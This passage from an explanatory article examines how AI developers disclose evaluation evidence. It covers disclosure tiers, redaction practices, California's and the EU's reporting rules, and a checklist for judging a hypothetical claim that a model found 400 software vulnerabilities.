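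| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies or evaluators | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private question sets |

ISED proposes a similar division but treats doubtful cases differently. The Forum would share information more widely only when highly confident that it won't do harm, while ISED would publish by default and deliberately withhold particular details. The difference affects STREAM, which calls for labs to explain publicly how they got a model to perform at its best. The Forum would generally keep that information in the middle tier. As a compromise, STREAM accepts an independent body's confirmation of the sensitive details.

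The Forum would also let some results determine how much a lab publishes. It reports that some experts want labs to disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability than when the model has one. This makes sense as a safety measure, since explaining how a model fails gives an attacker little help. But readers would then see the fullest evidence mainly when a lab reports that the ability is absent, and a sudden lack of detail might suggest that the lab has found it.

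Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. Details of an unpatched flaw need to stay secret only until people have installed the fix, whereas instructions for making a pathogen may need to stay secret indefinitely. Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the lab decides what is valuable and outsiders can't tell whether the withheld information is also embarrassing. Anthropic described its November redactions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument if faster development is dangerous, but any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors. An assessor should at least be free to say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR was.

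### What the law requires

AI safety laws deal with danger, so they mostly don't cover claims in mathematics or protein design. The most relevant one for public reporting is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. As passed, it applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The rule doesn't cover models trained with less computing, even very capable ones.

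The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed and why. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require example questions, the number of runs or a description of the human baseline, so a lab could comply with it and still do badly on STREAM.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and document the results, mainly for regulators. A voluntary code of practice also calls for developers to publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Labs can therefore choose whether to publish most of what a specialist would want to know.

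### A checklist

Suppose a company announces: "Our new model, Kestrel, found 400 critical vulnerabilities in popular open-source software. Experts confirmed 92% of the findings they reviewed, and Kestrel outperformed professional testers. We have published a hash of every finding."

| Question | What the announcement offers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| What does the headline number count? | 400 "critical" findings | Whether the model or the maintainers rated them critical |
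| Who checked them, and how did they choose? | "Experts" and a rate of 92% | Whether that means 46 of 50 or 368 of 400, and whether they picked the most promising |
| How many attempts were there, and what did they all cost? | Nothing | The number of projects and runs, and the total bill |
| How much did people help? | Nothing | Whether staff chose the files or corrected the model |
| Which people did the model beat? | "Professional testers" | Their number, experience, time and tools |
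| What is secret, and has an outsider seen it? | A hash for each finding | Any independent view of the 400 descriptions |

The company could fill most of these gaps in a few sentences: "We scanned 2,000 projects once each, without human help, for $3 million in total. An outside firm picked 50 findings at random and examined them in full. It judged 46 real and 21 critical." A reader could then estimate that about 170 of the 400 findings are critical, with a 95% interval of roughly 115 to 225, and that each of those cost about $18,000 to find. The comparison with professional testers would still mean little until the company described the testers.
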